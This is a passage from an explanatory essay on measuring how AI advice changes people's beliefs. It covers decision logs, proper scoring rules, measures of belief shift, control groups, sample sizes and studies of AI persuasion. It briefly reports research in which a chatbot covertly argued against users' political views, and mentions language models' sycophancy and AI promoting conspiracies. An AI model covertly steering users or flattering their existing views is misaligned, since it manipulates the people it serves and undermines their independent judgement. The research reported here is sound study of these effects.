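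Besides missing an influence that works, people can sense an attempt that mostly fails. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of about one percentage point. Yet users were slightly more likely than a control group to think that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They trusted it about as much as the control group did.

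### Helpfulness is a different question

Companies that want to know whether an AI tool affects decisions often ask users how helpful they find it. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) directly compared perceived helpfulness with the effect on decisions by asking 278 people about products on Amazon, where an AI-generated summary of customers' reviews appears alongside the reviews. The participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags for a friend.

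Participants rated their attitude to each item and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales at three stages. They first saw only the product's title, picture and description, then either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. The researchers measured each source's influence as the change in rating immediately after it appeared, counting movement towards the source as positive. To make favourable and unfavourable summaries comparable, they reversed the judgements in Amazon's own text, for example by changing a fast autofocus to a slow one.

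The summaries moved attitudes by 0.64 points on average in the direction they favoured, and unfavourable summaries moved them more than favourable ones. A summary moved attitudes by an estimated 0.9 points or so when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 when it came after, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved more towards the reviews.

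After rating each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. Reviews ranked well ahead of the AI summaries, with an average rank of 1.33 against 2.36. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." But in about 28 per cent of cases, people ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had influenced them more. The reverse was true in only about 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them, although they had not planned this analysis in advance.

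That is probably true to some extent, but helpfulness and influence can differ even when people judge both correctly. Suppose a favourable summary comes first and raises someone's rating of the camera from 3 to 5. Four enthusiastic reviews then convince her that the summary was right. She can't go above 5, so the reviews have no measured influence, although she may have good reason to call them the most helpful thing she read. The kettle manager might find an analysis helpful because it confirms her plan and lets her stop worrying. She might also find an analysis unhelpful because it is long and badly organised, yet drop the kettle because of a figure on its fourth page.

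Ratings of an AI model's quality have the same weakness. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice tailored to its users, found that the AI changed people's behaviour without detectably changing how much they trusted or liked it, how competent they found it, or how highly they rated its advice. However, people who received advice tailored to their context said they felt more influenced than those who did not. Asking people directly about influence can therefore detect something that a satisfaction survey misses, even if any one person's answer is unreliable.

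### How often people think they use AI

People may struggle to say even how often they consult an AI model, which a survey might ask instead of asking about influence. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied simple tasks that take less than five minutes, such as arithmetic or naming Olympic medallists. One group said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI. Another group did the tasks and could use a chatbot. The first group chose AI for 33 per cent of tasks, but the second used it for 47 per cent. For the easier versions, the figures were 20 and 38 per cent.

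Yu and colleagues used separate groups because stating a preference might have affected what people then did. The comparison therefore shows that people underestimate their AI use on average, but not which individuals misjudge themselves. It also covers only predictions, and people might be more accurate when recalling what they did last week.

Participants also overestimated how much time AI would save them. They expected it to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, and it made people about 10 seconds slower on the easier versions. Experience did not correct the mistake. People who were required to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5 per cent of later tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for people who had started out working alone. They were also less likely to think the tasks would be quicker without it.

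A firm comparing managers who use AI with managers who don't should check its software logs as well as asking the managers, because some who say they rarely use AI may use it often. Like the managers' answers, the logs won't show whether AI influenced anyone, but they will show when it could have.

### What to ask people anyway

Self-reports are still useful for learning what only the person can tell us. The kettle manager can say which finding struck her, which sections she skipped, and that a colleague told her about a rival at lunch. An interviewer can then check her account against other records. If she says she dropped the kettle because of a safety recall, and she could have read about the recall only in the AI's analysis, that is some evidence that the analysis mattered. Her explanation is much weaker evidence if the recall was already in the note she wrote before reading the analysis.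 Her stated reasons need this check because people who say they listen to humans over AI may still have changed their views more after reading the AI's summary.

The user's confidence is also worth recording, but she should state it at the time because she may later misremember it, as she might any other belief. It is evidence only of how sure she feels, so measuring her understanding requires a test.

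A user who suspects that an analysis is pushing her towards one option should check its claims and look for what it left out. But neither suspicion nor a lack of it shows whether the analysis has influenced her.

A user who is asked whether an analysis changed her mind can't fully know the answer. She has to remember what she believed before, and Wolfe and Williams' readers recovered only about a quarter of their change when they tried to do this. She also has to know what she would believe now without the analysis, which nobody can observe. Her answer is useful alongside a judgement she recorded beforehand, but it can't replace one. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. He does this to be sure that the idea began with him, but it also gives him a record of what he thought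 before using AI.

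## Recording a judgement before and after, and measuring the shift

Naaman habitually writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI. Measuring a shift also requires a second record, made after reading the AI's output, that answers the same question in the same form. Each record needs a choice, a probability and the main reason for the choice.

### Taking the two records

The manager should start by writing a question that will mean the same thing before and after she reads the analysis, such as "If we launch in March, will the kettle earn back its costs within two years?" "Will the kettle do well?" is too vague, because her idea of doing well could change as she reads. The answer to the first question can eventually be checked, but only if she launches the kettle. She can add a second question that will have an answer whatever she does, such as whether a particular rival will cut its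 price by June.

She then writes down her choice and her probability separately, because neither can be reliably inferred from the other. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked 531 lay people to read short profiles of offenders. For each offender, participants estimated the probability of a re-arrest within three years and predicted whether one would occur. When they put the probability below 50 per cent, they still predicted a re-arrest about a quarter of the time. Only a third of participants always predicted a re-arrest when their estimate was above 50 per cent and no re-arrest when it was below.

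The main reason for a judgement is worth recording because it can change when nothing else does. Suppose the manager wanted to launch because retailers had asked for a kettle, and now wants to launch because a rival is leaving the market. Her choice and her probability may be the same, but she should now be watching for news about the rival instead of news about what retailers want.

She should keep this first record out of the chat. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree too readily with what a user already believes. If she tells the model that she is 60 per cent confident and keen to launch, it may write an analysis that supports her view, and her belief may hardly move because the analysis only repeated her own opinion.

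After reading, she answers the same questions again, ideally before looking back at her first answers. Some experiments show people their old answers during the second round, which prevents the misremembering that Wolfe and Williams found but may also keep people close to those answers. A short gap between the two records leaves less time for other news to affect her, although it doesn't rule out other causes.

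### Getting an honest probability

People may state a probability that they don't believe, for example to sound decisive or to get a product approved. A proper scoring rule discourages this by marking forecasts so that people get their best expected score by stating what they really think. One such rule is the Brier score:

(r − o)²

Here *r* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the manager really believes that the kettle has a 60 per cent chance of success. The table gives the scores she can expect from four answers. The last column uses a simpler rule that takes the distance between *r* and *o* without squaring it.

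| Stated probability | Brier score if it succeeds | Brier score if it fails | Expected Brier score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

She gets the best expected Brier score by reporting what she believes. The simpler rule isn't proper, because she would do best under it by claiming certainty. If her real belief is *q* and she reports *r*, her expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (r − q)². The first part is the same whatever she reports, and the second is the penalty for misstating her belief. Exaggerating by ten points adds only 0.01, which won't deter a manager whose budget depends on the launch.

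Fogliato and colleagues paid participants a bonus of up to 20 cents for each of 25 cases, based on the Brier score for 13 cases and the accuracy of the yes-or-no answer for the other 12. Some participants answered both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. Only their second answers counted towards the bonus, but the researchers didn't tell them this, so those participants had a reason to take care over both answers.

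A manager working alone has nobody to pay her, but she can test her estimate with an imaginary bet. If she has put the kettle's chance of success at 60 per cent, she can ask herself whether she would rather win a prize if the kettle succeeds or if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 in which 60 are red. If she prefers the bag, her real probability is below 60 per cent, and she can reduce the number of red balls until she has no preference.

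### Five ways to express the shift

Researchers summarise such records in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same data.

The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which a person drops the initial answer for the AI's, usually counted among the cases where the two disagreed at first. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is

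(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who starts at 40, sees advice of 80 and finishes at 60 has moved 20 of the 40 points towards it, so the weight of advice is 0.5. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down in their list of formulas, which would give 2.)

The other two measures don't require the AI to state a figure. The change in probability is the second probability minus the first, in percentage points. The change in log-odds compares the odds, p / (1 − p), on a logarithmic scale:

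ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)] − ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

When a belief rises from 60 to 80 per cent, its odds rise from 1.5 to 4. This multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and adds 0.98 to the log-odds. The multiple is easier to read, so the table below uses it. The table applies the measures to six people and assumes, for simplicity, that each answers "yes" above 50 per cent and "no" below it.

| Before | AI's figure | After | Agrees with the AI? | Switched? | Weight of advice | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
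|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 60% | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | +20 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 80% | 80% | Yes | No | 1 | +20 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | Yes | No | Undefined | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 20% | 60% | No | No | 0.43 | −30 | 0.17 |
| 58% | 60% | 64% | Yes | No | 3 | +6 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 99% | 99% | Yes | No | 1 | +4 | 5.2 |

Five of the six agree with the AI in the end, but four of those five agreed with it from the start. Agreement will also be high if nearly every case has the same answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from an AI tool. The eight who made their own diagnosis first ended up agreeing with the tool on 89 per cent of findings. But the tool marked only 11 per cent of findings as present, so a radiologist who marked every finding absent without looking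 at the X-rays would also have agreed with it on 89 per cent.

The switch fraction avoids both problems if it counts only initial disagreements. Those eight radiologists changed 70 of their 10,560 answers (0.7 per cent) after seeing the tool's output. Where they had initially disagreed with the tool, they changed about 5 per cent of their answers. A study could report either figure as its switch fraction. Raees and Papangelis define the measure as a share of all decisions in their text, but as a share of initial disagreements in their formula.

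Switching also misses changes in confidence. The person in the table who falls from 90 to 60 per cent has lost most of her certainty but counts as unmoved because she still says yes, while someone who moves from 49 to 51 per cent counts as having reversed her view.

The weight of advice captures partial movement, but it is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the formula divides by zero. Schultze and colleagues found that such advice can still make people more confident. When the advice is close to the initial estimate, small movements can produce large values, like the 3 in the table. In their re-arrest experiment, Fogliato and colleagues excluded every case in which the algorithm's estimate was within five points of the participant's. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway or from one in which half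 the people adopted the advice and the rest ignored it. A manager can't use the measure if the analysis runs to several pages without giving a probability.

The change in percentage points is the easiest measure to understand, and the manager can compare it directly with her threshold. But a move from 95 to 99 per cent counts as only four points, although the person now thinks failure is only a fifth as likely as before. The change in log-odds reflects this, and it also shows how strong the person took the evidence to be. If the kettle manager moves from 60 to 80 per cent, she has treated the analysis as about 2.7 times as likely to appear if the kettle will succeed as if it will fail. A favourable result from the sharp analysis would justify that multiple, but one from the vague analysis would justify a multiple of only 1.4. However, log-odds are infinite at 0 and 100 per cent, and near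 those extremes a small slip on a slider looks like a large change of mind.

Readers' conclusions can depend on which measure a study reports. In the re-arrest experiment, participants who answered twice had an average weight of advice of 0.37, which suggests that the algorithm influenced them considerably. Yet they changed only 10 per cent of their yes-or-no answers, and their agreement with the algorithm rose only from 62 to 65 per cent. One likely reason is that they saw the algorithm's probability but not its yes-or-no prediction. When asked, participants estimated that they had changed 34 per cent of their yes-or-no answers on average, more than three times the true figure.

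### Detail and tone

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, used two of these measures together to study how the style of an AI's reply affects beliefs. They asked 304 US adults to judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. After each judgement, the adults read an AI reply and judged again. The replies were either brief, with one source and one fact, or detailed, with several of each and some statistics. Their tone was hedged, neutral or emphatic. The replies to factual claims were always correct, but participants didn't know this.

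The researchers recorded whether people changed sides and how many points they moved towards the AI's position. They then sorted the responses into five groups:

- In 21 per cent of cases, people changed sides to agree with the AI.
- In 29 per cent, they already agreed and became surer.
- In 9 per cent, they kept disagreeing but became less sure.
- In 22 per cent, nothing changed.
- In 19 per cent, they moved away from the AI's position.

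A count of switches would have missed the second and third groups, which together are nearly twice as large as the first. The last group is surprisingly large, partly because people misread the replies. They were wrong about which side the AI had taken in about 10 per cent of cases, and the share moving away fell to 12 per cent when the researchers used the side people thought it had taken. A manager should therefore note what she thought the analysis recommended, because she may have misunderstood it.

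Detailed replies shifted people's beliefs more than brief ones and made people more likely to change sides. A neutral tone moved beliefs the most, by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for an emphatic tone and 10.6 for a hedged one. Emphatic replies shifted beliefs more than hedged ones but didn't detectably lead more people to change sides, so a study that recorded only people's stances would have missed the difference. People who were less sure at the start also shifted more.

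Every participant read an AI reply before answering again, so the experiment compares styles of reply with each other, not with no reply. Some of the small shifts, in either direction, may come from people placing a slider slightly differently the second time.

### Whether to judge first or see the AI's answer at once

Asking for a judgement first makes a change visible, but it may also affect how much people rely on the AI. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, while someone who sees the AI's answer before giving her own may anchor on it, which means she starts from that answer and adjusts too little.

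The radiology experiment compared the two orders. Eleven radiologists saw the tool's output together with the X-ray, and the eight described above made a provisional diagnosis first. When the tool marked a finding as present, those who saw its output at once agreed 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who judged first. Seeing the output at once improved accuracy when the tool was right and reduced it when the tool was wrong. On the findings where the correct answer was clearest, radiologists who saw the output at once were 96 per cent accurate when the tool was right, compared with 94 per cent for those who judged first. When it was wrong, the figures were 62 and 66 per cent. Overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups.

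Judging first didn't detectably slow the radiologists down, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But those who judged first found the tool less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. With so few radiologists, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences, and the ones it found are uncertain.

The earlier re-arrest experiment, with far more participants, found no anchoring. About half of the participants saw the algorithm's estimate alongside the offender's profile, and the rest answered first, then saw it and could revise. Those who answered first gave final estimates that were on average 13.3 points from the algorithm's, compared with 16.1 for the other group. The two groups' yes-or-no answers matched the algorithm's equally often and were about equally accurate. People who answered first also reported revising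 their probabilities more often (59 per cent of the time, compared with 36). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that writing down a first estimate may have made them more aware of the algorithm's influence.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed these data and questioned whether the two orders were equivalent. They compared each group with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between a person's own answer and the algorithm's. The ideal score differed between the groups, so similar accuracy did not mean they had used the algorithm equally well. The people who answered first did better by this standard. They came closer to the right overall amount of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the algorithm.

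Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. People who saw the estimate immediately never recorded an answer of their own, so researchers have to infer their reliance. Both groups were lay people who typically spent about ten seconds on a case, unlike a manager who thinks about a launch for days.

Other experiments are also inconclusive. According to the radiology paper, Green and Chen found that answering first made predictions slightly more accurate, while Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced reliance on wrong advice.

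People who judge first often keep their answers even when they shouldn't. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, the person adopted the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Together, these figures imply that people switched in just under 30 per cent of disagreements.

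Berger and colleagues propose a different use for the first judgement. If a person and an AI independently give the same answer, that answer stands. If they differ, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this by combining answers already in the datasets. In all ten datasets, the method was more accurate than letting people revise their own answers, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. In disagreements, the second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when the AI was right, but also 53 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The method was more accurate because the AI was right in 77 per cent of all cases. It would need a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

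Someone checking her own decisions is better off recording a judgement before she sees the AI's analysis, because otherwise she has nothing to compare her final decision with. This is harder for a firm studying staff who normally see a tool's suggestion at once, because asking them to judge first changes how they work. The firm could ask a randomly chosen group to judge first, then compare their final decisions with those of the other staff to see how much judging first affects the outcome. To measure the effect of the tool itself, it would also need a group that works without the tool.

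### A decision log for one person

The log needs only a few lines for each decision. Its first column is a version of the note that the manager already writes before opening an analysis, and she doesn't edit it afterwards. This is how her entry for the kettle might look:

| | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Question | If we launch in March, will the kettle earn back its costs within two years? | Same wording |
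| Choice | Launch with an ordinary first run | Launch with the larger first run |
| Probability | 60% | 80% |
| Main reason | Two retailers have asked for a kettle | A rival is withdrawing its kettle |
| What would change the choice | Below 37.5%, drop it; above 64%, order the larger run | Same thresholds |
| What the analysis recommended | Not yet known | Launch |
| Other news since the first record | None yet | None |

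The log shows that her probability rose by 20 points, that the rise took her past the threshold for a larger order, and which finding she thinks was responsible. A yes-or-no record would show only that she launched as planned. In two years she can add the outcome. Her Brier score will have improved from 0.16 to 0.04 if the kettle succeeds, or worsened from 0.36 to 0.64 if it fails. One result can't show whether the analysis improved her judgement, but an average over many entries can begin to. She should log every decision on which she consults the model, because the ones she remembers later will probably be those where it made an obvious difference.

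With a longer log, she can also check her judgements without knowing any outcomes. If her first probabilities are sound and she interprets each analysis correctly, her belief should rise about as much as it falls over many decisions. The sharp analysis had a 60 per cent chance of raising her belief to 80 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of lowering it to 30, for an average of 60 per cent, which is where she started. If her belief in success has risen in 18 of 20 entries, with no large falls to balance the rises, either she starts out too pessimistic or she gives favourable analyses too much weight.

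## Showing that the AI caused the change

The kettle manager's log records a rise from 60 to 80 per cent, but part of that rise might have happened without the AI's analysis. People often change their answer when asked the same question again, whatever they have read in between. To find out how much of a change the AI caused, a researcher has to compare its users with similar people who answered the same question without it.

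### Why answers change without AI

The manager may change her decision about the launch because thinking about it again led her to notice a cost she forgot or correct a careless estimate. The analysis prompted her to reconsider, but taking a walk might have done the same. If so, her firm could get the same benefit by asking its managers to answer every question twice.

Extreme answers also tend to become milder. A stated probability depends partly on a person's lasting view and partly on chance, such as her mood or the last thing she heard. People who give unusually high answers are more likely than others to have had chance push them upwards, and it probably won't push them as far the second time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose managers' first answers average 55 per cent, their second answers have the same average and spread, and the correlation between the two is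 0.8. Managers who first say 90 per cent will then, on average, say

55 + 0.8 × (90 − 55) = 83 per cent

They drop by seven points without learning anything. A firm that tried out an AI model only on its most confident managers would see their confidence fall, and might wrongly conclude that the model caused the fall.

Regression to the mean can affect even a randomised experiment if every group talks to an AI. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who agreed at least moderately with an economic claim that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Everyone discussed the claim with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some people first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. Without a warning, agreement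 with the claim fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which the researchers report as a 28 per cent reduction in persuasion.

The warning made a difference, because regression to the mean would have lowered both groups' answers about equally. But nobody in the experiment answered twice without talking to ChatGPT, so we don't know how much of the 1.20 came from persuasion. If 0.20 of it was regression, ChatGPT's effect was 1.00, and the warning removed 34 per cent of that.

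People who read the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT. But the warnings in the autocomplete experiment didn't reduce the shift in attitudes, and *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found the same for labels. Perhaps people argue back when they think an AI is working against them, but not merely because they know it is an AI.

Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. Psychologists call the clues to that answer demand characteristics. Someone who has spent ten minutes with a chatbot that argued for a policy can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see. An employee whose firm has just paid for an AI model may guess that her boss wants to hear that it changed her mind. A control group doesn't solve this problem if its members don't get the same clues. Researchers can reduce the problem by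 hiding the key question among others, asking it again months later, or measuring a choice that requires participants to give something up.

### What each control isolates

The right control group depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| What the control group does | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Answers with no advice | The whole effect of using the AI, including any extra thought it prompts |
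| Answers, reconsiders without AI, and answers again | What the AI adds to a second look |
| Talks to an AI about something irrelevant | The content of the conversation, apart from the experience of chatting with an AI |
| Reads the same facts as ordinary text | The effect of conversation, apart from the facts |
| Searches the web | What the AI adds to research people could do anyway |
| Gets advice from a person | The difference between an AI adviser and a human one |

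A firm deciding whether to pay for an AI model should compare it with whatever its managers would do without one. If they would search the web, a control group that does nothing will overstate the model's influence. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that conversational AI increased people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did (cited in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Without the search group, the experiment could have shown that people learned from the AI, but not that they would have learned about as much by searching.

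It is hard to give a control group exactly the same facts as the AI's users. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared AI conversations to 200-word persuasive messages written by the same models. The conversations were 41 per cent more persuasive with one model and 52 per cent more with another. Some of this difference may come from extra information, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and had room for more facts. Aslanov and Felmer avoided this problem by giving their chatbot users and readers identical texts.

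Comparing AI with human advisers has similar complications. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked AI models and 56 elite competitive debaters to change people's views on British policies, without telling people whether they were talking to a human. The AI moved views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 0–100 scale. However, its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In a later experiment, the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. It was then no more persuasive than the debaters, who had received extra coaching by that time. So the amount of text seems to explain much of the AI's advantage.

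An experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared a chatbot conversation to a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate. Any difference between the two groups could come from the adviser, the medium or the length.

Researchers can also control for regression and second thoughts by having an AI argue for a claim with some people and against it with others. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Belief rose substantially when the model argued for the theory and fell substantially when it argued against it. Regression would have moved both groups the same way, so it can't explain the gap between them. A firm could give some managers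 the best case for the kettle and others the best case against it, but this would test one-sided arguments rather than the analysis they normally read.

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment reveals the effect of assigning people to a type of conversation, but not, without further assumptions, the effect of what happens in it. In its example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned an uncivil chatbot will probably respond differently and so have different conversations. Similarly, if a firm randomly chooses which managers get a model and lets them write their own prompts, it can measure the effect of giving them the model. But if the managers who got the most detailed analyses changed their minds most, the detail may not be the reason, since they may have asked for it because they were already unsure.

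### Thirty per cent with AI, twelve without

Suppose a firm asks its managers a yes-or-no question about a launch and runs an AI analysis without yet showing anyone the result. It then randomly splits the managers who disagree with the model's recommendation into two groups. One group reads the analysis and answers again, and 30 per cent switch to the model's answer. The other group reconsiders for the same length of time without the analysis, and 12 per cent switch. The analysis therefore raised the switching rate by 18 percentage points.

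Of every 100 readers, 30 switched, and about 12 would probably have switched anyway. This assumes that reading the analysis never stopped anyone from switching. If it did, then more than 18 of the 30, and possibly all of them, switched because of the analysis. The firm can't tell which managers switched for that reason.

Berger and colleagues' data imply a switching rate close to 30 per cent when people and AI disagree. The 12 per cent is invented, and the right figure will vary with the question. People will rarely change their answer to a sum they have checked, but may often change a hurried guess.

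To plan the experiment, the firm needs to know how many people to include. Researchers conventionally want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80 per cent power, while accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two switching rates. With rates of 0.30 and 0.12, this gives 77 people per group, and a slightly stricter version of the formula gives 80. These are people who disagree with the model at first. If only a third of managers do, the firm must start with about 480 to end up with two groups of 80.

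Detecting a smaller effect requires far larger groups. The firm would need about 265 people per group to detect a rise from 12 to 21 per cent, which is half the original difference. Measuring an effect precisely is harder than detecting it. If 30 per cent of one group of 80 switched and 12 per cent of the other did, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 30 points. The firm could be fairly sure that the analysis changed some answers, but it wouldn't know whether the effect was small or large.

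### Testing one person or a small team

The kettle manager is only one person, so she can randomise decisions instead of people. For each decision, she writes down her first judgement and then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she reads the AI's analysis and answers again. If it lands tails, she spends the same time thinking without AI, answers again, and only then reads the analysis. She loses little by running the test, because she always sees the analysis before she commits to a decision. After tails, she can also check whether her second answer had already moved towards the AI's recommendation.

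She should toss the coin after recording her first judgement, because knowing that she is about to get help might make her less careful. If the coin lands tails and she reads an analysis early anyway, she should still count that decision under tails. Otherwise, she would remove decisions from the comparison group for a reason connected to the outcome, since she is most likely to look early when she is unsure.

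The design has weaknesses. What she learns from one analysis may influence later decisions she considers without AI, which would make the AI's effect look smaller. She may also think less hard on her own if she knows an analysis is coming.

The main problem is that one person makes few decisions. Suppose a user has disagreed with the AI 20 times and switched to its answer five times after reading its analysis. Her switching rate is 25 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 11 to 47 per cent. If she would switch 12 per cent of the time after a second look without the AI's analysis, her record is consistent both with the AI having had no effect and with it having changed her answer in a third of the disagreements.

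She would need about 80 disagreements of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the 18-point effect. At two disagreements a week, that would take more than a year and a half. She can learn more from each decision by recording how far her probability moves instead of whether her choice switches. Suppose the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the analysis moves her 8 points further towards its recommendation than thinking alone would. About 25 decisions of each kind would be enough.

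Including colleagues speeds this up, but decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Suppose a firm assigns some managers to use AI and others not to, and records 20 decisions from each. If the correlation between one manager's decisions is 0.1, the number of decisions is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, after dividing by

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

So 80 decisions by four managers would provide only about as much information as 28 decisions by 28 different people. If each manager instead tosses a coin for every decision to determine whether to read the analysis, the differences between managers largely cancel out. The result would apply to those four managers, though, and others might respond differently. Managers who discuss the same launch should share a coin toss, because one who reads the analysis may tell the others about it. For larger trials, *Principles and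 Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance that draws on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

### How far AI can move beliefs

The strongest evidence that AI changes beliefs comes from large experiments on politics and conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory. Some discussed that theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against it, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with an AI. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 per cent.

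*Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues posted corrected data covering 2,044 believers, and the reduction was still about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the procedure on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them.

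Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, extended the method to 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Talking to the AI reduced their confidence in these claims more than an unrelated dialogue or a simple statement that the claim was wrong, so being told they were mistaken does not fully explain the change. The strongest believers changed most, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Showing that the AI influenced them most would require comparing them with equally strong believers in the control group.

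In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed 19 AI models to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. On average, those the AI tried to persuade ended up about 9 points closer to its position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Instructing the models to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked better than the other seven strategies, which included storytelling and appeals to people's moral values.

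In these experiments people only had to move a slider, but the experiments with debaters ended with a test of behaviour. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a chat about a neutral subject, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. This is better evidence than a rating because people gave up real money. But the stakes were small, and people might have donated partly because they thought the researchers expected it.

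*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested how much of this influence remains in ordinary use. The 3,160 participants first used the researchers' own AI assistant for four weeks. Then one group's assistant began making covert arguments about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, while the other groups had an unmodified assistant. At the end, some of those with the unmodified assistant had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

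The covert arguments changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, although a more sensitive measure based on three questions did detect a small effect. The single open conversation changed support by 21 points. That figure can't be compared directly with the smaller ones from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, because it counts people who moved into support. On the study's five-point scale, the open conversation moved attitudes by 0.49 points, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the covert arguments moved them by 0.05 points, or about 1.

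One reason for the difference is that the assistant rarely made the covert arguments. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of people never saw a mention. Adjusting for the people who never saw one roughly doubles the estimated effect, but it is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the arguments received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose conversations offered few, but they were no more persuaded.

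Timing may also contribute. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people had read the covert arguments days or weeks before the final survey.

### How long the change lasts

Beliefs that shift after a conversation with AI often move back, but not always completely.

| Experiment | Effect soon afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | Belief down by about 20% | Still present after 2 months |
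| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, political views | About 9 points on average across all models | 36–42% of the effect of the model followed up, GPT-4o, remained after 1 month |
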